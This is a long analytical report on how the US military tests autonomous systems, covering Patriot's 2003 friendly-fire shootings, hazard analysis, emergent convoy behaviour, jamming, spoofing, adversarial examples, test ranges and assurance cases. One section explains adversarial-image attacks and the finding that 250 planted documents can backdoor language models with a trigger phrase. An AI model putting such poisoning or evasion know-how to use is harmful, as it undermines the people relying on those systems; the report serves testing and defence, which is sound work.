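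However, an operator can also reduce what the machine has to do. If a truck hands over to a person at every construction site, testers do not need to show that it can steer between workers. An operator who watches for errors might also reduce the number of tests. To show that the truck alone misses fewer than one dangerous obstacle in 1,000, testers need 2,995 runs without a miss. With an operator, they could show that the truck misses fewer than 1 in 100, which takes 299 runs, and that the operator overlooks fewer than 1 in 10 of its misses, which takes 29. That is 328 trials, though with slightly less confidence.

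This saving is partly illusory. It depends on the truck and the operator failing independently, but a remote operator who sees through the truck's camera will be blinded by the same fog. Each of the 29 trials also requires the truck to make an error, and a truck that errs once in 100 encounters would take about 2,900 encounters to make 29 errors. Testers can insert errors artificially, but an operator will stay far more alert when errors appear every few minutes than when they appear once a month.

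Tate's claim is therefore convincing when a person has only seconds to step in, but doubtful in cases like the construction-site handover, where the truck has already stopped and can wait.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system combines a radar, missile launchers and a control station whose software classifies what the radar detects. The Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary of its classified report on the system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly succeeded every time. But Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

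The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's electronic identification query received no reply, and the battery crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

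The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, and the board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Tornado's identification system had probably lost power without warning its crew. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

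US Central Command put more emphasis on the Tornado. According to the military news report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the crew that shot it down had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the existing rules. The two accounts are compatible, since a working transponder would have prevented the shooting and narrower criteria might have prevented it too.

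*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down. It gives the personal views of Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of Patriot experience. After the Tornado shooting, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it, and the first available launcher destroyed the F/A-18. The standby safeguard was a change to the concept of operations, and rehearsing it with the batteries in automatic mode might have exposed the danger.

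The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties.

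That imbalance shows how hard the problem would have been to find by testing. If both shootings count as false identifications, the system made an error about once in every 20,000 friendly sorties. Yet two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. To show in advance that the error rate was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without an error. They could more easily have tested what the crew did when the software was wrong.

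The board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. But Hawley points out that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. He also thinks the automatic mode gave operators too few chances to influence a decision. Adding more would create the kind of real-time teaming that Tate considers hardest to assure.

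People wrote the rules that Patriot's software followed, so the case is a limited guide to systems that learn. The RAF's investigators could find the classification criteria and judge them too broad, whereas a neural network has no such list to inspect. However, developers could retrain a network on the aircraft flying in a region. The lesson about trust applies more directly because it concerns the crew. Excessive trust may be even more serious with learning systems, since operators who came to trust last month's version may not notice that its weaknesses have changed. But the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so the case cannot show how far excessive trust was to blame.

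### Why safety is harder to show than capability

Tate observes that testers have historically focused on what a system can do, and much less on confirming what it won't do. As with the robot arm, no number of trials can rule out every hazard, and they don't help with hazards nobody has thought to include.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a structured way to look for missing hazards. It treats an accident as a failure of control, and it can find dangers even when no part has broken. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then ask how each command could be dangerous, and finally what might cause that to happen. For the truck's brakes, the dangerous commands might be:

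- no braking when a pedestrian steps out;
- braking when another truck is following too closely to stop;
- braking too late;
- releasing the brakes before the truck has stopped.

The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, shortly before its flight tests. Although the programme had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre intended to return the aircraft safely to human control might have been unsafe.

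These results are impressive, but they do not show how many hazards remained unfound. STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. Two teams working separately could roughly estimate the total number of hazards with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team found 50 hazards and the other 40, with 20 in common, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 / 20, or 100. The teams would have found 70 between them, leaving about 30. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to miss the same obscure hazards.

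Testing itself is also dangerous, because the major bugs that Haugh and colleagues expect in early software may persist into operational testing. An uncrewed aircraft that stopped responding to its controllers at 200 metres per second, with half an hour of fuel left, could travel 360 kilometres, far beyond the boundaries of most test ranges. Range staff therefore need a way to end the flight that does not depend on the software under test.

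Testers also need evidence that a machine is safe enough to test, but much of that evidence comes from tests. They can begin with simulation, then run the software on a small, cheap vehicle before driving the real truck slowly on an empty range. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the small vehicle won't reproduce the truck's weight or braking. The Department of Defense warns against fixing safety problems only after they cause a failure, and against adding safety monitors late in development.

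### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour can result from simple rules. For example, each truck in a convoy might brake 10 per cent harder than the truck in front, as a precaution. If the leader brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the next truck brakes at 2.2 and the one after that at 2.42. The tenth follower would need 2 × 1.1^10, or about 5.2, but its brakes can manage only 5. It may hit the truck ahead, even though every truck has followed its rule.

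A test of one truck would reveal nothing wrong, and a convoy of three would stop comfortably. Testers could still predict the problem by measuring how strongly each truck responds to the one ahead, because a ratio above 1 makes the response grow along the convoy. This would be harder with a neural network, because nobody has written down its ratio, and the ratio might change with speed or light. The Department of Defense's 2015 working group warned that small and seemingly insignificant factors can interact in this way. The group also asked how testers would recognise emergent behaviour. For example, if half the convoy unexpectedly takes another road, that might be a fault or a good decision.

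In a Pentagon test of a much larger group in October 2016, three F/A-18s released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The Pentagon announced the test the following January and reported that the drones had made collective decisions, flown in adaptive formations and adjusted when the group changed. The test showed that such a swarm was possible, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. The drones could interact in 5,253 different pairs and shared the same software, weather and messages, so the test is closer to one trial than to 103. One trial without a failure shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 95 per cent.

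The Department of Defense recommends building up tests gradually, from single components to whole vehicles and finally teams. This makes it easier to find the addition that caused a problem.

### Jamming, deception and corrupted data

An enemy may deliberately create the conditions in which a machine fails. Haugh and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that an enemy repeatedly tricks into avoiding collisions with objects that are not there. A pilot would probably look out of the window and ignore the warnings.

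**Jamming** drowns out a radio signal with noise, so the machine loses its satellite position or its link to an operator. The machine can usually detect the loss, and testers can check what it does next. Jamming can severely affect even simpler weapons. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it, and that Russian electronic warfare reduced this to 6 per cent within six weeks.

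**Spoofing** replaces a real signal with a false but plausible one. A spoofed truck may calculate with high confidence that it is on the road while it drives into a river. Testers therefore have to check whether the truck compares its sources of position data, for example by flagging a mismatch when its satellite position has moved 200 metres but its wheel rotations show only ten metres of travel.

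**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. A small colour image might contain 150,000 numbers. An attacker who knows how each number affects the model's score for the correct answer can adjust all of them slightly to lower that score, and the tiny effects add up. Random noise of the same size raises the score through some numbers and lowers it through others, so the effects mostly cancel. If every number has equal influence, the attacker's change has about 390 times (the square root of 150,000) the effect of typical noise. Real networks are more complicated, but this explains why a model can pass thousands of tests with noisy images and still be easy to fool.

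Such attacks also work on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The network they targeted misread it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the network, which an enemy might lack.

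**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the training data. The trained model may behave normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

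That result came from language models and may not apply to a truck's vision network. If it does, sampling the training data would be a poor defence. If 250 pictures in a million were poisoned, a random check of 299 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. Tests of the finished truck would probably miss the problem too, unless they happened to include the trigger.

### Adversarial testing

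Adversarial testers take the enemy's role and look for ways to make the system fail. The truck might never meet a one-in-a-million failure scenario by chance, but once an enemy discovers that scenario, they can set it up every day.

Haugh and colleagues suggest treating the test environment as an opponent in a game. A program controls the weather, obstacles and other conditions in a simulation, and learns which combinations defeat the autonomous system. As the system learns to cope with them, the program searches for new ones. This can reveal weaknesses in the concept of operations and the training data as well as in the software.

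Someone who understands the mission must then judge the results. An unrestricted opponent may defeat the system with heavy rain at minus 40 degrees, an impossible combination that a commander can safely ignore. The likelihood of a deliberate attack depends on the enemy's knowledge and resources, so testers might report how much effort each attack took. A sticker that anyone could print is a more urgent problem than an attack that needs a copy of the truck's software.

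The Department of Defense wants testers to repeat these attacks as they learn more about the system, check each layer of its defences, and send teams of mock attackers against systems already in service. It acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing these vulnerabilities and that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. Its guidebook entry on adversarial testing gives no figures for how many weaknesses the method finds.

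### What the ethics entry asks testers to show

The Department of Defense's five ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testers have no established standards for applying them, so the ethics entry in the department's guidebook is mostly a list of failures to look for. Testers should report the full range of conditions in which a system is and isn't trustworthy, find out whether people can switch it off when it misbehaves, check for unjust discrimination, and make sure that contractor secrecy does not hide how it works.

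Testers can measure some of this. For governability, they can order the truck to stop in many situations and record how often and how quickly it stops. For equity, they can compare how reliably it detects pedestrians of different ages or skin colours. They would need about 430 encounters with each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 95 and 90 per cent.

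Responsibility is harder to measure. The department describes a system that commanders urgently want for a coming operation, where it could save lives. The system has not been tested in some of the conditions it will face, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The department asks whether anyone could ethically use it but does not answer. Testers can tell the commander which conditions are untested and what went wrong in the others, but the commander still has to decide whether the lives the system might save justify the risk.

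## Test ranges, staff and schedules

Testers can tell a commander more about a system when they have a suitable range, the right colleagues and enough time. Money and good management could fix most shortages of these, but the Pentagon has made heavy cuts to its operational test office since May 2025.

### Recording what really happened

To judge the supply truck's perception, testers need ground truth, which is an independent record of where everything was. The truck's log may show a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, but only a separate instrument can show that she was 14 metres away, or that the truck failed to detect a second pedestrian behind her. The range therefore has to track every person and vehicle in the scene, and its clocks must be synchronised with the truck's. If the truck is travelling at 15 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second would look like a perception error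 of 1.5 metres.

According to the Department of Defense, existing test equipment is outdated because it was designed for older kinds of system. Ranges also lack the computing power, data storage and automated tools needed to evaluate autonomous behaviour.

Testing long missions also requires space. A truck that drives for ten hours at 54 km/h covers 540 kilometres. On a 30-kilometre circuit, it would repeat the same route 18 times, so the test would show little about how it copes with unfamiliar roads.

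Radio spectrum is a less visible constraint. Barton (2025), in *Testing Without Being a Tester*, interviewed Bill D'Amico, a retired Army and Johns Hopkins engineer, who thinks that a test of a team of autonomous machines may need several wireless networks:

- a network for the team itself, with the jamming, poor lines of sight and limited bandwidth of a real battlefield;
- a nearly perfect network that records which machine knew what, when and where;
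- an ordinary test link that reports how each vehicle is performing;
- a secure link through which range staff can monitor the machines and override them.

If the team and the range staff shared one network, a jamming trial could leave nobody able to stop the truck. Separate networks also help testers tell a bad decision from a lost message. D'Amico accepts that a range with plenty of bandwidth could combine some of the links.

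Most demonstrations of autonomous teams have used networks without a central hub, but most military radios transmit in time slots allocated in advance. D'Amico warns that these radios could slow a team's decisions, so a team that does well in a demonstration may do worse with them.

### Tools that stay with one programme

Few tools for testing autonomy exist, and the Department of Defense says that most were built by individual programmes for their own use. The next programme may therefore pay to build much the same thing. CNAS recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, perhaps including shared models of terrain and enemies. This would save money, but a mistake in a shared enemy model would mislead every programme that used it.

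D'Amico and two colleagues proposed Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), a software tool that has spread slowly. It monitors an autonomous aircraft during a test and takes control if the aircraft breaks a limit, such as a minimum altitude, so that range staff can recover the aircraft and repeat the trial. TACE also mixes real and simulated participants. In one demonstration, two small uncrewed aircraft worked together to find and track a simulated ground vehicle.

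After five years of development and demonstrations, TACE was still not fully in use at the main test ranges, though staff at Edwards Air Force Base have since begun testing with it. D'Amico now consults for a company that one of TACE's developers founded, so he may be generous about TACE's merits, but he has less reason to exaggerate how slowly the ranges adopted it.

Tools can also become unusable. Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona built a portable wireless network for testing a mobile howitzer, and typically covered the area with six solar-powered nodes on hilltops. The range retired the network because some of its hardware could not meet newer security standards.

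The Test Resource Management Center is investing in shared facilities. The Department of Defense lists the investments as on-demand cloud computing, faster networks, automated data management, wireless updates for software under test and research into measures of trustworthy behaviour. It gives no budget or delivery dates, so it is hard to tell how much they will reduce the shortage. The department has also left a directory of suitable ranges and tools to a later edition of its guidebook. Until then, test planners may struggle to find out whether another programme already owns the equipment they need.

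### Making systems work together

Integration testing checks whether the parts of one machine work together, and interoperability testing does the same for separate systems. The Department of Defense gives the example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor. Each could pass a bench test on its own. Software can cause a similar conflict if a navigation program assumes that a vehicle can turn more sharply than it can.

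Problems between systems often arise because they interpret the same term differently. Suppose a scout drone sends a supply truck a message that a road is "blocked". The drone's software uses that word for any obstacle, but the truck's uses it only for an obstacle that a truck cannot drive around. The truck turns back from a road it could have used, even though the message arrived intact and both machines met their specifications. The department says that the standards now in development describe only simple task structures, so testers cannot rely on them to prevent such misunderstandings.

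Software updates multiply the work of testing. If six systems operate together and each has three versions in service, there are 729 possible combinations of versions. Testers could limit themselves to pairs of systems, but they would still have 135 pairs of versions to test and would miss any fault that appears only when three systems operate together. If the systems handle information at different classification levels, testers may also not be allowed to bring all the records together.

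### Who is missing from the test team

The Department of Defense describes experienced testers who have no training in autonomy, AI specialists who have never worked in military testing, and other staff, such as contracting officers, who may know neither field. A range engineer might test a vision network as if it were a radar, at a few distances in clear weather, and miss its sensitivity to the angle of the sun. An AI engineer might report 99 per cent accuracy on a set of photographs without asking what happens when mud covers half the camera. Having the two work together helps only if each learns enough to question the other.

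Participants in the August 2015 workshop also called for psychologists and sociologists. A psychologist could design a trial that distinguishes how much operators say they trust a machine from how much they actually rely on it. A sociologist might study how adding a machine changes the way a platoon divides its work. Engineering degrees do not usually teach these research skills.

The department's guidebook recommends eleven methods for the personnel challenge, including cognitive instrumentation and run-time assurance. Recruitment and training are not among them, which is consistent with the department's decision to exclude organisational roles from the guidebook's scope. Most of the recommended methods require qualified testers, so they offer little help to a manager who lacks them.

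### From phases to continuous testing

Testing in separate stages suits a machine that stays the same after delivery. The Department of Defense says that traditional purchasing rules assume a system will not change after delivery, so a programme may have no money or staff to test an autonomous system after fielding.

Under continuous testing, a single plan covers the system's whole life, and results go into a shared record that later testers can use. If developmental testers measure the truck's braking on wet gravel and record the software version, load and tyres, operational testers don't need to repeat the trial unless one of those has changed. Operational testers can also ask in advance for measurements they will need.

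The conflict between speed and quality that the department acknowledges is partly about how closely testers work with developers. Testers who work beside the developers see faults while they are cheap to fix, but they may absorb the developers' assumptions about which roads matter and may help make design choices they later have to judge. Testers who arrive at the end have no stake in the design, but they find the faults after the factory has built 200 trucks. A sensible compromise is to share data from the start and leave the final judgement to people outside the programme, though that probably takes more testers than either arrangement alone.

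In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the department's test rules with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. GAO concluded that the department could buy weapons faster if it adopted more of those practices. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the missing ones were early involvement of testers, iterative testing, connected digital models and records, and continuing feedback from users.

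The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The comparison has limits, because a company can often release a product early and learn from complaints, but this is unsafe when the fault could be a truck failing to stop for pedestrians. Still, the comparison suggests that speed and good testing conflict less if testers start early.

### The cut to the operational test office

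In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports to the secretary and to Congress. DOT&E is separate from the developmental test office that published the guidebook.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth projected that the order would save more than $300 million a year.

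The order cut the office's civilian positions by between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official counted 82 civilians.

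Staffing has since partly recovered. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate audit from June, show 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The space and strategic warfare team fell from 14 posts to three and then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but there are still nearly four for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before the staff cut.

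Hegseth argues that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that delayed weapons. He later put the broader argument more sharply: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait two years for a thoroughly tested drone are also at risk while they wait. Autonomy arguably strengthens this argument, because the developer may have replaced the software by the time a long independent review is finished.

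Critics reply that the department has not published the analysis behind the cut. In an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked who had calculated the savings and said that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations from December. The projected saving is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027.

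The office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directorate's head was a named sponsor of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's work on testing AI and systems that change over time. Staff also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which they need to judge trials involving jamming.

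The end of contractor support also disrupted access to the office's test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. GAO (2026) found that a work stoppage caused the disruption, which lasted about two months. Continuous testing depends on shared records like these.

By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. According to Military Times, GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Some programmes had left the oversight list because their testing was complete or the department had cancelled them. Much of the evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size.

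Even so, the case for speed is stronger than the case for this cut. Early, repeated testing needs people who can work on many programmes at once, and the office now has fewer of them. Other test organisations may have lost people too. MeriTalk's *GAO* article reports that the department shed more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about a tenth of the total, without consistently analysing the effects.

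The office has also withdrawn its annual reports from public view. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports a defence official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is a reasonable worry about new reports, but it is less persuasive for old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. The reports were also one of the few public sources that might show which test difficulties actually delay programmes. In the latest, DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, the office asked for "significant and sustained investments" in modern test facilities, including those for AI.

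### The pace of drone buying

Drone purchases add to the testing workload. In December 2025, the department announced a programme to buy small attack drones in four rounds, beginning with 30,000 from twelve companies at about $5,000 each and rising to 150,000. Operators steer many drones of this kind, so some may need little autonomy testing.

Cheap drones make live trials more affordable. To show that a drone fails less than once in 100 flights, testers would need 299 flights without a failure. Even if every flight destroyed the drone, the trial would cost about $1.5 million, or 1 per cent of the first round. Range time is a tighter limit than money. At 20 flights a day, testing one design would take 15 days, and testing all twelve on one range would take 180 days.

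### Old complaints and new ones

Participants in the August 2015 workshop partly conceded that problems with test ranges, staff and schedules were not unique to autonomous systems. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. D'Amico recalls that people were already blaming test ranges for delays decades ago, unfairly in his view. GAO's 2025 and 2026 audits covered weapons in general.

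The old complaints would apply even if a soldier drove the supply truck. The army would still want modern computers, tools that programmes share and testers who join early, and frequent software updates would still strain the schedule. The new complaints come from removing the driver, who could tell testers what she saw and why she turned, and could stop the truck if something went wrong. Without her, the range needs instruments to compare the truck's model of its surroundings with the actual surroundings, an independent way to stop the truck, and staff who understand how its software decides.

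Those needs are new, or at least much greater than before, but they are a fairly small part of what the lists describe under infrastructure, personnel and continuous testing. General investment in test ranges would therefore help with autonomy, but could easily leave out what only autonomous systems need.

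## From listed challenges to test methods

A planner who knows why the supply truck is hard to test still has to choose tests for it. IDA in 2019 and the Department of Defense in 2025 both tried to help with large tables that match their challenges to test methods. The tables are a good source of ideas, but they don't show how much testing a challenge needs or when to stop.

### IDA's tables

In his 2019 briefing, Tate first arranged the ten challenges in a grid with eleven autonomous capabilities: perception, reasoning, deciding, three kinds of machine learning, self-organising behaviour and four aspects of teaming with people. A cross in the grid means that testers need tools for that combination of challenge and capability.

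He then tabulated the same challenges against nine methods. Four are familiar: designed experiments, observational studies (watching a system without controlling the conditions), surveys, and modelling and simulation. The five new ones are formal methods, explainable AI, cognitive instrumentation, adaptive red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and rapid sequential test design, in which testers quickly choose each test using the results so far. The table below counts the crosses.

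| Challenge | Capabilities (of 11) | Familiar methods (of 4) | New methods (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumenting machine thinking | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Linking performance to autonomy | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Comparing AI models to reality | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Quality of training data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Elevated safety concerns | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Emergent behaviour | 6 | 3 | 4 |
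| Post-fielding changes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Concept of operations and training | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Human trust | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The four teaming columns contain 25 of the 56 crosses in the first table. That fits Tate's claim that teaming is harder to assure than full autonomy, but it isn't independent support, because he presented both the table and the claim.

Modelling and simulation has a cross for every challenge. The challenge of instrumenting machine thinking has the fewest methods, with three, and two of them largely restate the challenge.

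A planner can trace a row to the equipment it requires. For example, a truck that retrains itself every night falls under post-fielding changes, for which Tate's methods are simulation, formal methods, red-teaming and rapid sequential test design. Using rapid sequential test design, testers could run a short series of tests each morning, concentrate on whatever looked worse than the day before, and stop early if nothing did.

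A spreadsheet behind the briefing's slides links each method to resources. Rapid sequential design needs three:

- force-on-force simulation, in which two sides fight;
- live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real vehicles, people in simulators and computer-generated forces;
- virtual tools for testing human-machine teams.

IDA classed the first two as existing resources that needed expansion or modification, and the third as a future one. A planner in 2019 could therefore have started with simulated battles but would have had to build the teaming tools or wait for them. This is the most practical part of IDA's work because it helps a programme decide what to buy, though the spreadsheet has no costs or dates.

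### The guidebook's matrix

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook includes a table of 29 methods against its fifteen challenges. About 200 of the table's 435 cells, or 46 per cent, contain a mark.

| Challenge | Methods marked (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Safety | 21 |
| Testing as a continuum | 19 |
| Human-autonomy teaming | 18 |
| Test adequacy and coverage | 16 |
| OODA loop; integration and interoperability | 15 each |
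| Exploitable vulnerabilities | 14 |
| Personnel | 13 |
| Requirements; black box components | 12 each |
| Data | 11 |
| Ethics; dynamic learning | about 10 each |
| Mission evolution | about 9 |
| Infrastructure | 6 |

Four methods are marked for almost all of the fifteen challenges. The "end-to-end" process, a framework for combining the other methods, is marked for all fifteen. Live, virtual and constructive testing is marked for fourteen, assurance cases for thirteen and run-time assurance for twelve.

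Modelling and simulation has only two marks, although IDA had recommended it for everything. The count is probably low because the department gave separate rows to several methods that rely on simulation, such as domain randomisation and boundary search, not because it lost confidence in simulation. The counts therefore depend partly on how the compilers divided up the methods.

The marks in the matrix also don't always match the text. The end-to-end process is marked for fifteen challenges, but the department explains how it helps with only six. The entry on personnel recommends eleven methods, while the matrix marks thirteen.

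A mark means only that a method can help with a challenge. Assurance cases have marks for every challenge except requirements and infrastructure, and system-theoretic process analysis (the structured search for hazards) has marks for both of those. A planner who treated the matrix as a checklist could tick all fifteen challenges with an assurance case and a hazard analysis, without running any new tests. A high count also doesn't mean that a challenge is well covered. Safety may have 21 methods because testers are well equipped for it, or because no single method is good enough.

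Blank cells are a little more useful. For example, the matrix cell for AI model testing under human-autonomy teaming is blank, so a planner whose main worry is the handover between truck and operator can probably leave that method for later.

The department gives better advice when it describes the end-to-end process, which alternates between broad simulation and a few realistic trials. It recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then dropping conditions where a component is already known to fail or to succeed easily. Testers can then use the expensive trials to examine what remains uncertain.

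### What formal methods can and cannot prove

Formal methods have only four marks in each table. Where they work, though, they prove that a property holds in every case the model covers, which no number of trials can do.

Suppose the truck's controller has three modes (driving, waiting and reversing), a permission setting that the operator turns on or off, and a sensor that reports whether the road behind is clear. That makes 12 states. A model-checking program can examine all of them and prove that the truck never reverses without permission. Haugh and colleagues give the similar example of proving that the software for selecting a course of action can never get into an infinite loop.

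Engineers can check such properties in finished software or design the software to have them from the start. Haugh and colleagues consider the second approach more important because it can assure much more of the software's behaviour. Developers mostly use it for safety-critical or security-critical systems and for expensive one-off projects such as deep-space probes.

The IDA researchers named three limits:

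- **Scalability.** Adding 20 on-off variables to the truck's controller turns 12 states into 12.6 million, and adding 40 turns them into 13 trillion. Modern tools can examine many states at once, but the growth eventually defeats them too.
- **Scope.** Engineers cannot prove every property they want, and rules about people are the obvious example, as with the robot arm. Assurance may also come at the expense of performance.
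- **Rigidity.** Any change to the system may invalidate the proofs until engineers apply the methods again to the new specification.

The third limit seems to conflict with Tate's table, which has a cross for formal methods under post-fielding changes. One explanation is that engineers can prove limits on what may change, for example that the truck can learn new routes but never alter its braking code. The department put no mark for formal verification under dynamic learning, which is the safer judgment for a system that can rewrite any part of itself.

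The department's view had changed little by 2025. In the guidebook, it warns of high initial costs, heavy computation for large systems and a poor fit with complex interactions in the physical world. The last two are essentially the limits of scale and scope that IDA described seven years earlier. For further reading, the department points only to a DARPA programme on software that resists cyberattack, which is a very different problem from judging whether a truck has interpreted a road correctly.

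Researchers can now prove some narrow facts about neural networks. For example, they can prove that no change below a certain size to the pixels of one photograph will alter its label, but the proof applies only to that photograph. Another approach is to prove something about a simple safety filter, such as the collision-avoidance filter described earlier, and leave the learning software unproven.

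Partial proofs can still save a lot of testing. Haugh and colleagues suggest using them to reduce the number of factors that testers must vary. If engineers could prove that three of the fifteen four-level factors don't affect the truck's planner, the number of combinations would fall from 1.07 billion to 16.8 million.

### Building an assurance case

Since no method is sufficient alone, the results must be combined. An assurance case combines them by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The Department of Defense's 2015 working group traced the idea to the safety cases that European industries had used for nuclear power stations, transport and aircraft electronics.

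Tate says that "a pile of evidence is not an argument." An invented case for the truck shows the difference. Its main claim is that the truck can safely carry supplies without a driver along one gravel road, by day, at up to 54 km/h.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away | The trials used the same cameras and software version that will enter service | 299 random live encounters without a miss | No children and no rain |
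| It stops within 42 metres of detecting one | Stopping distance depends on speed, delay and grip, which engineers can measure | Braking trials on dry and wet gravel | No trials with a full load |
| An operator can stop it if it fails to react | The stop command bypasses the driving software | 59 random commands, all obeyed | No evidence that the operator would notice in time |

Every trial succeeded, but 299 encounters without a miss show only that the truck misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians. If it passes ten a day, it could still miss one every ten days. Nobody has tested whether operators notice a missed pedestrian, so officials cannot rely on the operator to make up for these misses. A summary of the results would look excellent, but an official who read the whole case should reject the claim as it stands.

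More testing would help only slowly. Even 2,995 encounters without a miss would leave open the possibility of one every hundred days. The army might do better to narrow the claim by closing the road to pedestrians, then testing whether the closure works. Such restrictions are normal, because an assurance case supports fielding only in specific conditions.

The department advises developers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The last column of the table is a simple version of this. Programme staff may write the case to win approval and overlook the most damaging defeaters, so an independent reader should look for them too.

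Confidence in separate claims is also hard to combine, as the department acknowledges. If testers are 95 per cent confident in each of three claims, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent.

Tate objects to writing separate cases for safety, security and reliability. He asserts, while acknowledging that he offers no proof, that a single case for overall dependability would be easier and more efficient. The truck example partly supports his view, because an enemy who deceives the truck's camera causes both a security failure and a safety failure. But a combined case would be longer, and each certifier would have to find the relevant parts.

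### Why programmes rarely reuse evidence

In 2015, the working group complained that arguments about safety and security were mostly manual, subjective and often impossible to reuse. Existing regulations also relied implicitly on tradition and the past failures of similar systems, but a truly new autonomous system may have no similar predecessors. The group feared that officials would then demand unaffordable amounts of testing based on vague and duplicated arguments about risk.

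The group proposed standard data formats so that results from early research could reduce the number of factors in the final operational tests. It also wanted templates for common arguments and assurance cases built from reusable blocks of evidence. It compared this to case law, in which earlier decisions set precedents.

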